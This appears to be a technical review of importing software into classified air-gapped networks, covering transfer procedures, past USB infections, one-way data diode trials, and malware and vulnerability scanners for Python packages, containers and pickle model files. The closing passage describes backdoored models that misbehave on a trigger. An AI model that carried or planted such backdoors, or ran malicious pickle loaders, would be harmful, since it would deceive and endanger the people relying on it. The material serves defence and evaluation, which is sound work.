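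In terms of the two models in the previous section, the write test protects secrecy, while only the scans and any judgement the approver applies protect integrity. The second scan may be weaker than it looks, because the Department of Defense guide requires sites to update their malware protection at least every 30 days, so the scanner on the high side can be a month out of date. The updates must also be imported, and the guide gives antivirus definitions from NIPRNet as an example of an import that staff must log. A site that falls behind on imports will therefore be scanning new files with older definitions.

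Neither list of import steps includes comparing digests, which takes little effort and would catch files damaged or substituted during the transfer. DCSA does require the agent to compare files with the originals during an export.

### Why exports are harder

Most of the detail in these documents concerns data going the other way. The table combines the two American procedures.

| | Import, low to high | Export, high to low |
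|---|---|---|
| Agent | Trained and appointed | Trained and appointed |
| People present | One is enough | Two throughout |
| Justification | No written one listed | Written mission justification |
| Review of content | Two malware scans | Expert review and keyword search for classified content |
| File formats | No limit listed | Plain text, HTML, JPEG, BMP and GIF, unless an official approves another |
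| Programs | Allowed | Barred, though source code can leave as text |

DCSA's examples of imports are antivirus updates, patches and new software, so importing programs is normal. To move a program out, a contractor has to export its source code as text and compile it again on the other side. DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, a page of answers for contractors, confirms that only exports require two people to be present, although the owner of the information can require more.

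The export rules are strict partly because Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet in 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks. US Cyber Command issued its order on removable media, CTO 10-133, the same year. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), a copy of an inspection item from a military security checklist dated 17 June 2026, still cites the order. Inspectors check that every SIPRNet machine has writing to removable media disabled by default, that administrators enable it only through device-control software and with specific approval, and that a senior official has approved each person who transfers data from the network. They also check for a current list of those people and for written procedures.

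All five checks concern data leaving SIPRNet. A researcher's disc of Python packages only has to be read there, which the ban on writing does not prevent. An older document shows one way the order did affect imports. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* is undated, but it uses the name the agency had before it became DCSA in 2019. It required contractors to suspend all transfers from SIPRNet until the agency had approved new procedures. Contractors who wanted to use flash drives also had to scan them with an NSA sanitising tool for transfers in both directions.

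Australia's rules are also stricter about exports than imports. *Data transfers* (2026), a set of Australian government guidelines published in June 2026, requires a trustworthy person or service named by the chief information security officer to review, authorise and digitally sign anything that leaves a Secret or Top Secret system. Staff then validate the signature and search the text for keywords. Manual imports need only follow the scan and quarantine rules from the previous sections, but the guidelines hold users accountable for whatever they bring in. Staff must also verify the whole transfer log of a Secret or Top Secret system at least once a month. Ideally, each entry records who authorised the transfer and why, what moved, when, how and between which systems. This log review does provide a check on imports, but only after the software is already inside, and the work grows with the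 number of packages.

The Australian guidelines and the SIPRNet checklist are current. The 2020 manual is a good public description of how contractors' transfers worked, but it is no longer the rule. According to DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*, contractors now follow a new Assessment and Authorization Guide, which they download from a restricted government system or request by email. The March 2026 minutes call this guide "newly published" and record industry's view that inspectors should treat it as guidance, not as new requirements. Under its own terms, the Department of Defense guide had to be reissued, cancelled or certified as current within five years, by April 2021. Anyone relying on it now should ask the department whether that happened.

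### The infections behind the rules

In 2008 a worm called agent.btz spread through both classified and unclassified American military networks after arriving on a USB drive. *xLED* (2017) repeats reports that a foreign intelligence agency supplied infected drives to shops near NATO headquarters in Kabul, and that someone plugged one into a laptop attached to US Central Command. *GAIROSCOPE* (2022) instead places the infection at an American base in the Middle East, as did William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, when he publicly confirmed the breach in 2010. The two accounts could both be true if the drive was carried from Kabul to the Middle East, but the shop story rests on press reports. Both papers are about leaking data from isolated computers and mention the case only as background.

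*COVID-bit* (2022) quotes a description of the agent.btz worm as the most serious breach of the U.S. military's classified computers. *HVACKer* (2017) cites publications reporting that the worm did no damage, and calls it the first confirmed infection of a secure U.S. government network behind an air gap. The breach was presumably considered serious because the worm had reached systems that were supposed to be out of reach.

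The Department of Defense responded to agent.btz by banning removable flash drives, as *Mind The Gap* (2024) recounts. The ban did not last in that form, and the contractor checklist for CTO 10-133 already allows flash drives with scanning. Agent.btz is the one infection that clearly changed the rules for classified networks. It made the most convenient medium suspect, which gives sites a reason to still prefer burning discs.

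Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, also travelled on USB drives. According to *PIXHELL Attack* (2024), experts believe it targeted the control systems in Iran's nuclear facilities. It was designed for sabotage, so it could work without sending data back out. Some of its components had valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two hardware companies, so a signature check alone would not have blocked them.

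Stuxnet's effect on the rules is harder to trace. The worm drew attention to industrial control systems, and guidance for those systems now looks much like the procedure for classified ones. *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), from NIST, the American standards institute, recommends scanning media before and after use, using write protection, keeping logs, and reformatting a drive before it moves to different equipment. It also recommends the digest check that the two American manuals leave out of their import steps. The guide doesn't mention Stuxnet, so any link is an inference.

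Espionage cases have continued since then. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes findings by ESET, a Slovak security company, that a group called GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal data from isolated European government systems on at least three occasions. *PIXHELL Attack* mentions a 2023 report that attackers with suspected links to China used more than 15 different implants to extract data from air-gapped systems at industrial organisations in Eastern Europe. None of these accounts ties the later attacks to a change in the rules for classified networks.

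### What a count of cases can show

ESET also analysed 17 sets of espionage tools built over 15 years for air-gapped networks, including four that emerged in 2020. All 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows, SecurityWeek reported.

The count of seventeen out of seventeen partly follows from the way ESET chose its cases. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022), a talk by two ESET researchers, defines the subject as malware with an offline, covert means of communication between an isolated system and the attacker. Without a network, removable drives are the obvious way to carry such messages. The definition leaves out malware that arrives inside a software update and never reports back, which is the case that matters most to someone importing packages. The count is good evidence that spies who want data out of isolated Windows machines use USB drives, but it is little help in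 estimating what share of all intrusions came that way.

Some sources give larger figures. *RAMBO* (2024), for example, refers to more than 25 pieces of malware that targeted highly secured and air-gapped networks, but it names only 14. *Mind The Gap* also names all 14, so the larger figure adds little that a reader can check.

At least one reported case came by another route. *PIXHELL Attack* recounts that in 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security said Russian hackers had reached isolated systems at American electric utilities through outside vendors. A poisoned Python package would resemble that case more than agent.btz. In the USB cases, the drive carried malware that nobody had meant to transfer. A new disc, a write-protect test and a competent scan are sensible defences against that, but they do much less against malicious code inside the file that the researcher asked for, which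 an agent could deliver while following every step correctly.

The recorded cases also involve Windows computers, whereas machine learning research mostly runs on Linux. ESET found no framework of this type for Linux. This is mildly reassuring at best, because attackers wrote for the machines their targets used, and the computer that burns the disc may well run Windows.

Case reports prove that a route was used, but they can't show how often the controls worked, because nobody publishes how many imports went through safely or how many infected files a scan stopped. According to the March 2026 minutes, American contractors had about 4,550 active classified systems. If each received one import a week, which is only a guess, contractors alone would make some 237,000 transfers a year. A handful of known infections over 15 years would then be a tiny rate.

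The number of infections is also unknown. *AirHopper* (2014) says it is reasonable to assume that most similar cases never become public, and those that do can take years. SecurityWeek notes that one sample of a tool called USBStealer dates from 2005, but the first public description appeared in 2014. Without the number of infections or the number of imports, nobody can calculate a failure rate for manual imports from public reports.

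It is also unclear whether anyone was following the procedure when these infections occurred. The reports about agent.btz describe a drive of unknown origin in a military laptop, and nothing in them suggests that a trained agent, two scans or a write-protect test was involved. The case is a strong argument for having such a procedure, but it does not show how well the procedure works when people follow it.

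### How much a person can carry

The time a manual import takes can be estimated from the steps. The agent writes the data once, reads it twice for the scans and once more to load it. Let V be the amount of data, w the speed of writing, r the speed of reading and s the speed at which the scanner can work. Let n be the number of discs or drives and h the time to swap and handle each one. The total time is then

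T = V/w + 2V/min(r, s) + V/r + 4nh

For the scans, the formula uses the smaller of r and s because a scanner cannot work faster than the disc delivers data. The table applies the formula to one terabyte (10¹² bytes). It assumes equal read and write speeds, a scanner that processes 100 megabytes per second, one minute of handling per disc at each of the four passes, and a single burner or port. The speeds are plausible for ordinary equipment but were not measured at a classified site.

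| Medium | Speed | Number needed | Writing | Two scans | Loading | Total with handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD, 4.7 GB | 15 MB/s | 213 | 18.5 h | 37.0 h | 18.5 h | 88 h |
| Blu-ray, 25 GB | 27 MB/s | 40 | 10.3 h | 20.6 h | 10.3 h | 44 h |
| External hard drive, 2 TB | 150 MB/s | 1 | 1.9 h | 5.6 h | 1.9 h | 9.3 h |
| External solid-state drive, 2 TB | 500 MB/s | 1 | 0.6 h | 5.6 h | 0.6 h | 6.7 h |

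Transferring a terabyte on DVDs would take one agent 11 eight-hour working days, and even Blu-ray would take more than a working week. Using several burners in parallel would help, but someone would still have to label and load 213 DVDs. With drives, scanning takes most of the time. If unpacking archives slowed the scanner to 20 megabytes per second, the two scans would take nearly 28 hours, and the choice of drive would hardly affect the total time.

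Drives can run overnight without anyone swapping discs, but in special access facilities the Department of Defense guide requires official approval for unattended processing.

Most requests are far smaller than a terabyte. PyTorch with its GPU libraries is very roughly 3 gigabytes, which fits on one DVD and needs about 17 minutes for all four passes. A checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or 30 DVDs. Write-once discs fit the write-protect rule best and work well for packages, but they are impractical for checkpoints. Drives can hold checkpoints more easily, but they are among the least trusted media under the rules, and a drive taken in may never come back out.

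The solid-state drive can move a terabyte faster than a permanent link of one gigabit per second. Writing and loading take 1.1 hours together, plus the walk, while the link needs about 2.2 hours at its full rate. Data arriving over the link also needs scanning. The link's advantage is that nobody has to be there for each transfer.

The staff time needed for each crossing hardly depends on the size of the bundle. Suppose the request, the log, the handover and the walk take an hour per crossing, and a research group needs 3 gigabytes of new packages every working day. Daily imports on a solid-state drive would take about 22 hours of work a month, nearly all of it paperwork and handling. One monthly bundle of 60 gigabytes would take about an hour and a half. Any sensible manager would choose the monthly bundle, and packages would then wait an average of two weeks to cross.

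Most of the work for a link happens before the first file crosses, while discs take an agent's time on every transfer. Discs are probably the better choice for a group that imports software a few times a year. A group that wants new packages every day has good reason to go through the approval process for a link.

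## Experiments on the speed and reliability of one-way links

A one-way link is worth that effort only if files arrive intact, which is harder to ensure than on a two-way link because the sender never learns what arrived. Most published figures come from the companies that sell these links. For *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built their own data diode from off-the-shelf parts and ran hundreds of thousands of transfers over it.

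### Building a diode from fibre parts

Story and den Besten used a fibre-optic splitter and two media converters, which turn electrical network signals into light and back. Each converter has one port that sends light and another that receives it. Only one fibre joins the two converters, running from the low side's sending port to the high side's receiving port. They also covered the high-side converter's sending port with electrical tape.

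Cylab's *Data Diode*, a set of notes from a Belgian laboratory, explains that many converters stop sending when they stop receiving light, which takes the link down in both directions. Some models have a switch to turn this off. The splitter feeds part of the sender's light back into the sender's receiving port, so the converter detects a working link. The parts cost about $70 in spring 2025, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000.

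Part of the higher price pays for evidence that no data can come back. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025) describes a module whose input port has a light receiver but no light source. Germany's cybersecurity agency certified the module, but the certified policy covers only the direction of flow. According to a note in the document, the policy does not guarantee that data entering the module will come out at the other end. Reliable delivery depends on the software on each side, whether the diode is certified or home-made.

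### Why ordinary downloads fail

Most downloads use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which relies on acknowledgements that a diode blocks. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* explains that TCP numbers the data so that the receiver can detect gaps, and the sender retransmits lost pieces. TCP can't even open a connection through a diode, because that requires a reply from the receiver.

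Diode software uses the User Datagram Protocol (UDP) because it sends packets without a connection or acknowledgements. A proxy server on each side converts between UDP and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). The low-side proxy acknowledges the data itself, so "transfer complete" on the low side means only that this proxy has the file.

UDP has no way to recover a lost packet, and one missing packet is enough to make a wheel fail its digest check.

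### Four remedies for lost packets

The simplest remedy is to have the sender pause between packets, which gives the receiver time to process each one. This rate limit slows the transfer, and it doesn't help with packets lost for other reasons.

Repeating packets is almost as simple. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, groups packets into chunks of 100 and by default sends each chunk twice before sending the next. The two copies of any packet are 100 places apart, so a run of up to 100 lost packets can't include both. However, the link has to carry twice as much data.

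Forward error correction adds repair packets, which the sender computes from the data. In the smallest useful example, the sender has three packets, A, B and C, and computes a fourth:

P = A ⊕ B ⊕ C

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the packets bit by bit and writing 1 where an odd number of them have a 1. If B is lost, the receiver computes it as A ⊕ C ⊕ P. One repair packet can replace any one of the three, but not two. The open-source program UDPcast uses a larger code of this kind and lets the user choose how many repair packets to add to each group of 128 data packets.

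Another open-source program, lidi, comes from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. It uses a code called RaptorQ, which lets the sender produce as many repair packets as needed. According to Luby, Shokrollahi and colleagues (2011), in *RaptorQ Forward Error Correction Scheme for Object Delivery*, the receiver can rebuild a block from almost any set of packets about as large as the original. With a random set of exactly the original size, a compliant decoder may fail once in 100 attempts on average. With two extra packets, it may fail only once in a million.

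Digests can reveal damaged data but can't repair it. Luby and colleagues recommend attaching one to every file, because a single corrupted packet can ruin everything the decoder rebuilds. *Performance and fiability parameters*, part of the documentation for a modified version of lidi, similarly warns that RaptorQ can pass on corrupted blocks undetected.

*FLUTE* (Paila, Walsh and colleagues, 2012), a standard for one-way file delivery, combines several of these measures. The files travel with a table that can list each one's name, size and digest, much like a manifest. FLUTE also uses forward error correction, but the sender has no way to verify that anything arrived.

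### What the trials found

Story and den Besten connected two small Intel computers running Linux through their diode, and then two Mac minis. In each trial, they sent 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data and compared digests of the data sent and received. They ran 10,000 trials of each configuration. The sending computer started the receiving program and collected the results over an ordinary two-way cable, which would not be possible at a real site.

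To find out where packets went missing, the researchers wrote a bare program called "minimal", with no error correction. On Linux, 99.99 percent of the losses happened because the receiving program was too slow. The operating system keeps arriving packets in a small area of memory, the receive buffer, until the program collects them. Linux's default buffer holds 213 kilobytes, which a gigabit link can fill in 1.7 milliseconds. If the program spends longer than that writing to disk, the system discards whatever arrives until there is room again, so losses come in clusters. The remaining losses, about one packet in 50 million, also tended to cluster, with up to 109 packets missing from a single transfer.

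Clustering explains why some lidi transfers failed even though they lost a much smaller share of packets than the 2 percent of repair data that lidi adds by default. That setting provides about 10 repair packets for each block of 500. The default-setting transfers that failed after a buffer overflow had lost a median of 57 packets out of some 85,000, well under 0.1 percent. But if most of the 57 came from the same block, 10 repair packets could not replace them. With 50 percent of repair data, each block has about 250 spare packets, and all 93 transfers that lost packets at that setting recovered.

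The table gives the main Linux results.

| Program | Setting | Successful transfers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | No options available | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | No repair packets, 1 Gbit/s limit | 77.97% | 1.60 s |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets per 128, 750 Mbit/s limit | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 2% repair data (default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
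| pydiode | Each chunk once, no limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode | Each chunk twice, no limit | 100% | 2.35 s |
| minimal | No repair, 500 Mbit/s limit | 100% | 2.45 s |

The time for netcat, a general-purpose tool that comes with Ubuntu Linux, includes a one-second wait at the end. UDPcast was also unreliable at its default settings. The rows with 100 percent show the fastest settings at which Story and den Besten found no failures for each program. With lidi set to 50 percent repair data, the link has to carry 1.5 gigabits for every gigabit of data. That takes at least 1.5 seconds on a gigabit link, so lidi's 1.61 seconds is close to the best possible at that setting.

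Preventing losses may work better than repairing them. Writing to disk in a separate thread leaves the main thread free to collect packets. Large packets help on Linux because the program has fewer to handle. With no rate limit and the default buffer, minimal succeeded in 9.85 percent of trials with 1,472-byte packets and in 99.95 percent with 65,507-byte packets. A bigger buffer can help even more. On the Macs, small packets at 1 gigabit per second failed every time with a 213-kilobyte buffer and succeeded every time with an 8.4-megabyte buffer.

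Sending more slowly sometimes made transfers less reliable. When minimal used a single thread both to collect packets and to write them out, 99.61 percent of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 32.62 percent at 500 megabits per second. Some Mac configurations also did slightly worse at lower speeds. Story and den Besten do not explain this effect. The gaps between packets may let the processor go idle, and waking it may take long enough for the buffer to overflow, but they didn't test that. In response, they made pydiode send at a constant rate, with padding when it has too little data.

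The comparison is a little unfair to lidi, because the testers avoided settings that need administrator rights. ANSSI's *Tweaking parameters* tells administrators to raise the receive buffer to about 97.5 megabytes, enough for roughly 0.8 seconds of traffic at 1 gigabit per second. A site that runs its own diode servers can do this, and would probably need less repair data. The testers also used an old version of UDPcast, from 2012, which was the newest that Ubuntu's package manager offered.

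On a classified network, the size of a program's code may matter more than its speed. The receiving program runs on the high side and handles whatever an attacker on the low side sends, so reviewers will want to read its code. Pydiode has 1,887 lines and UDPcast has 7,709. Lidi has 3,592 lines of its own but depends on outside libraries with another 887,355.

### Sending a terabyte

At its fastest setting without failures, lidi takes 1.61 seconds per gigabit, so a terabyte (8,000 gigabits) would take 12,880 seconds, or about 3.6 hours. Pydiode would need 5.2 hours and UDPcast 8.8.

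It is less certain that the terabyte would arrive whole. Suppose each gigabit fails independently with probability p. The largest p that is still compatible with 10,000 straight successes, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

The trials therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in every 10,000 gigabits. At that rate, a terabyte would contain 2.4 failed gigabits on average, and the chance that all 8,000 gigabits arrived intact would be about 9 percent. The true rate is probably much lower, given how well lidi recovered at this setting. But showing with 95 percent confidence that 99 in 100 terabytes arrive whole would require sending about 300 terabytes in a row without a failure, which would take more than six weeks of continuous sending.

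If the terabyte has only one digest, a single failure spoils the entire transfer, because nobody on the high side can tell which part is wrong. At the pessimistic rate, the sender would need 11 attempts on average, or about 39 hours. If the import team instead cuts the file into 8,000 pieces and lists a digest for each in the manifest, the high side keeps every good piece, and resending the two or three bad ones takes about 4 seconds.

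The low side still has to find out which pieces failed. A list of their numbers is tiny, but it travels from high to low, so it counts as an export and needs the reviews that go with one. To avoid this, the site can send everything twice as a matter of routine. With N pieces and k complete passes, the chance that at least one piece is still missing is roughly

N × p^k = 8,000 × 0.0003² ≈ 0.0007

That is about 1 in 1,400, and sending takes 7.2 hours. Without a separate digest for each piece, the second pass would help much less, because both complete copies would be damaged 83 percent of the time. The formula also assumes that the two copies of a piece fail independently. Losses cluster, so finishing the first pass before starting the second is safer.

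Two passes won't help if the receiving program has stopped working. When a lidi transfer failed in the trials, the receiving program never exited, so the testers had to stop it with a 60-second timeout. UDPcast's receiver once waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet. ANSSI's *Command line parameters* describes a regular signal that lidi sends across the diode so that the high side can detect a lost sender. No equivalent signal can travel back to the low side, so someone on the high side has to monitor the receiver.

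### What vendors publish

The next table lists the advertised maximum speeds of a few products, taken from OPSWAT's *MetaDefender Optical Diode* (2025), Fox-IT's *Sophisticated protection against sophisticated attacks* (2023), Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode Whitepaper* (2021) and Patton's *Data Diodes*. The last column shows how long a terabyte would take to send at the advertised speed, excluding any repair data.

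| Product | Advertised speed | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| OPSWAT, small rail-mounted model | 10 to 50 Mbit/s | 9.3 days to 44 hours |
| Patton, industrial model | 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| OPSWAT, rack model | 100 Mbit/s, 1 Gbit/s or 10 Gbit/s | 22 hours, 2.2 hours or 13 minutes |
| Fox-IT | 1 or 10 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours or 13 minutes |
| Arbit Cyber Defence Systems | 1 or 10 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours or 13 minutes |

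The slow models suit sensor readings from factories and power stations. They could carry Python packages, but a large checkpoint would take hours or days to transfer.

Story and den Besten say that vendors publish no data on reliability. This is nearly true, but Arbit Cyber Defence Systems gives one figure, fewer than 3.75 × 10⁻¹⁰ "packets", in a row labelled as mean time between failures. If this means the share of packets lost, and each packet holds 1,472 bytes, the diode would lose about one packet in every four terabytes. But the company doesn't explain the figure or describe a test.

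The same white paper is more useful on planning for resends. The diode's software combines forward error correction with a digest check on each file, and the sending side keeps a copy of recent traffic so that an operator can resend a failed transfer by hand. To calculate the disk space needed, the company multiplies the daily traffic by the number of days it is kept, then doubles the result. A site that imports a terabyte a day and keeps a week's traffic would need 14 terabytes. The system accepts files up to half the size of the free disk space, so a one-terabyte checkpoint needs two terabytes free.

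### How far the results carry over

Story and den Besten tested two kinds of computer on a gigabit link. Their success rates may not hold at 10 gigabits per second, where Linux's default buffer would fill in about 0.17 milliseconds. They also found faults unrelated to the diode. The Macs crashed during long runs, in three cases after 35, 48 and 71 hours, and one network port on the Linux machines kept dropping the control connection. A link that has to run all year will probably have more of these faults than a laboratory test. A home-made diode would need the same approvals as any other new cross-domain equipment before anyone could connect it to a network like SIPRNet.

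None of the tested programs inspects file contents, but commercial systems can add inspection around the diode. In Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' design, for instance, the high-side proxy can pass each file to outside scanners and divert any file that one of them rejects. Scanning a terabyte once at the 100 megabytes per second assumed earlier for removable media would take 2.8 hours, nearly as long as sending it with lidi.

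## Tests of scanners on packages, containers and model files

Discs and diodes don't inspect the files they carry, so manual imports require two malware scans and sites add inspection equipment around their diodes. The value of a scan depends on its detection rate, the share of malicious files it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of clean files it flags. Both matter more for software than for documents because a guard can't rebuild a program into a harmless form. Rates in recent tests differ widely between Python packages, containers and model files, partly because the scanners check for different things.

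### Malicious code in Python packages

An ordinary antivirus scanner compares files with signatures, which are digests or byte patterns taken from known malware. This works well for known malware, but a package newly written for a single target has no signature.

Detectors built for packages check behaviour instead. They scan the Python code for warning signs, such as commands that run during installation, unexpected network connections, disguised text, or a name one letter away from that of a popular package. Some also run the package on an isolated machine and record what it does. But legitimate packages do many of the same things. For example, the installer for a GPU library may well download files and start other programs.

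*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors for PyPI, the public Python package index, wrongly flagged 15 to 30 percent of legitimate packages. Analysts had to look through more than 4,000 false alerts a week, and some organisations loosened their tools or turned them off. The paper proposes a competing detector, so it may emphasise the failures of earlier ones. But even a 15 percent false-alarm rate would make a scanner useless for large requests. If the errors were independent, a request for twenty wheels would have a 96 percent chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 33 percent if the false-alarm rate were 2 percent.

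Newer detectors do far better. *MalGuard* (2025) tested its detector on all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. The detector flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113 of them as malicious. The other 31 were false alarms, about 0.05 percent of all the packages. Twenty-five of these were demonstration packages uploaded as tests, and six were pranks, including one that only displayed "Crazy Thursday" messages.

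*One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a similar trial on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, with the detector tuned for a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day, so slightly more than half of its alarms were correct.

The same detector also monitored 1,596 packages that a large software company used. This is closer to what a classified site does, since it imports packages that people have asked for rather than everything that strangers upload. The company's security team accepted a much looser setting, with a nominal false alarm rate of 10 percent, because it catches more and the team had few packages to watch. The trial produced 1.24 false alarms a day, or about 46 in total. A security team can manage that number, though it is about 36 times as many per package as in the PyPI trial.

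The two PyPI trials are good evidence about false alarms but weaker evidence about detection. The *MalGuard* reviewers checked the 144 packages that the detector had flagged, and nobody knows how many of the other 64,204 were malicious. Most malware on PyPI is also aimed at whoever installs it. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to reach a Secret network would more likely spend years getting a backdoor into a trusted package, as the xz attacker did. Neither trial measured how well a detector finds such backdoors.

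### Known flaws in container layers

Container scanners mostly look for vulnerabilities, which are accidental flaws that an attacker could exploit. A scanner unpacks the image's layers, lists the components and their versions in a software bill of materials (SBOM), and looks each one up in a database of published flaws. Most published flaws have a CVE number, a standard public identifier. The scanner doesn't need to read the components' code, so it can warn that an image contains an old version of an encryption library, but it will pass a malicious program that nobody has reported.

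*Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) reports what six scanners found in widely used images from Docker Hub, a public site for sharing containers. Among the three that look for vulnerabilities, Grype reported 59.1 million findings, Trivy 45.0 million and OSV-Scanner 38.0 million.

Part of the gap between Grype and Trivy arises because Trivy failed on more images. It finished without error on only 79.9 percent of them, against 96.4 percent for Grype, and most of its error messages concerned a timeout while it waited for its own cache. The error figures imply a sample of about 53,000 images, which works out to about 1,160 reported vulnerabilities per completed scan for Grype and 1,070 for Trivy. A site that relied on Trivy and treated "no findings" as a pass would have admitted a fifth of the images without a completed Trivy scan, so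 it is safer to count a failed scan as a rejection.

Similar totals can still hide disagreement about which flaws are present. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) compares the reports of seven scanners on the same images, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of findings two tools share by the number that either one reports:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Trivy and Grype agreed most, at 69.4 percent. Vexy and Snyk reported no flaws in common, and the overlap among all seven scanners was zero. Different names for the same flaw explain only a little of the disagreement, because counting only flaws with CVE numbers raised the highest agreement to no more than 76 percent.

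Two papers differ on whether the quality of the component lists explains why scanners disagree. *Vexed by VEX tools* rules it out. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), however, Trivy and Grype agreed almost perfectly when both started from the same accurate list, even though they use different databases. That result comes from a small check on source code, with one repository per programming language and fewer than 20 reported vulnerabilities in each. It also covers only the two tools that agreed best in the comparison of seven. An accurate list probably helps, but it is unlikely to make all seven tools agree.

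*SBOMproof* (2025) finds that the number of CVEs reported for the same containers can differ tenfold between tools, partly because the scanners Trivy and Anchore repeat a CVE for every package built from the same source. Tools also report Linux kernel flaws because many images include some kernel files, but those flaws don't affect a container, which runs on its host's kernel. Removing the kernel packages changed the totals significantly.

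A vulnerability count is therefore a poor basis for accepting or refusing an image. Refusing every image with a known flaw would exclude nearly everything, and the effect of setting a maximum count would depend on which scanner the site used. The reports are more useful after the import, because when someone publishes a serious flaw, staff can search the component lists for images inside the enclave that contain the affected version.

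### Instructions in model files

The traditional PyTorch checkpoint can run code as it loads because it uses pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python runs in order, keeping intermediate results on a stack. Some instructions put a number or text on the stack. Others import a named Python function, call it with values from the stack, or alter an existing object.

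PyTorch needs these abilities to restore a block of weights. The file names the PyTorch function that builds the block and supplies the shape and number type, and the interpreter calls the function. But by default the interpreter will import any function on the machine, including those that run operating system commands. If a malicious checkpoint names one of those, the command runs during loading, before anyone has queried the model.

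Safetensors omits the instructions for importing and calling functions. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and the file cannot specify a function to run. GGUF, another common format for language models, has similar restrictions. These formats do not protect against bugs in the loader or against the separate Python files that some models need.

Pickle is still in use, though most popular new models avoid it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. All dated from the year to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 repositories (9.3 percent) contained a total of 9,544 pickle-based files. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had published some of the 929, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. The share is probably higher among older models, since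 safetensors is a fairly recent format.

Most pickle scanners list the functions that a file would import and compare them with a list of dangerous functions, safe ones or both. This method is weak because the same function can be harmless or dangerous depending on its use. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a part of an object by name. Many legitimate image-recognition model files use it to rebuild the model, but an attacker could use it to reach something harmful. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand all 21 files in the survey that Hugging Face's scanner had marked as unsafe, and found nothing malicious.

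They then tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 benign and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Compares imports with | Files it could scan | False alarm rate | Malicious files missed | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly a list of dangerous functions | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | A list of safe functions | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
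| DITTO | A list of safe functions, then an analysis of use | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 s |

The error rates count only the files that each scanner was able to scan. They therefore understate the errors of the three older tools, which all failed to process the same seven malicious files, even though a machine learning library would have loaded them. PickleScan caught every malicious file it scanned, but whether the other seven would be blocked depends on how a site handles files with no scan result. Fickling raises false alarms because its allowlist is so short that nearly every real model needs something outside it.

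DITTO lets the machine learning library open the file normally but intercepts the instructions before they run. It records what the file would import and call, drops the routine steps, and passes the rest to a language model, which checks whether the calls look like those used to rebuild a model. Dropping the routine steps cut the average record from 2,995 steps to 404 and reduced false alarms from 50 to 7.

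The team that built DITTO also assembled the benchmark and invented two of the attacks in it, so DITTO may do worse in other people's tests. The results also depend heavily on the language model. The default was a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano in its place, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that ran a command without doing real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. DITTO reached its default model over the internet, so a site could use it as tested on the low side. To repeat the scan inside the classified network, the site would have to install a local model and measure the error rates again.

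As an alternative to scanning, PyTorch can load a pickle in a restricted mode that permits only approved functions, and a research tool called PickleBall does something similar. These restrictions also stop some benign models from loading. PickleBall refused 51 of 252 benign models, including 36 of 51 from the YOLO family of image-recognition models.

The simplest policy for most sites is probably to import weights only as safetensors. When a model exists only as a pickle, the import team can load it on an isolated low-side machine and save its weights as safetensors. The new file will not match the publisher's digest, so the team should record the digests of both files.

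Scanners are still unreliable on model formats other than pickle. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes tests of the scanners built into Hugging Face, mostly on attack files in such formats. One scanner recognised none of the attacks. Another caught an ordinary malicious pickle but did not flag two files in a less common format, and a third flagged a file for reasons that did not match its contents. A site should therefore keep its list of accepted formats short.

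### Safe to load, unsafe to trust

A safetensors file can load safely and still contain a model that someone has trained to misbehave. A backdoored model works normally until its input includes a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wanted. Qin and colleagues list such models as a separate risk that their scanner does not address.

The experiments go back to 2017, when Tianyu Gu and two colleagues at New York University built *BadNets*. One of these networks recognised street signs about as well as a network without a backdoor, but it usually classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

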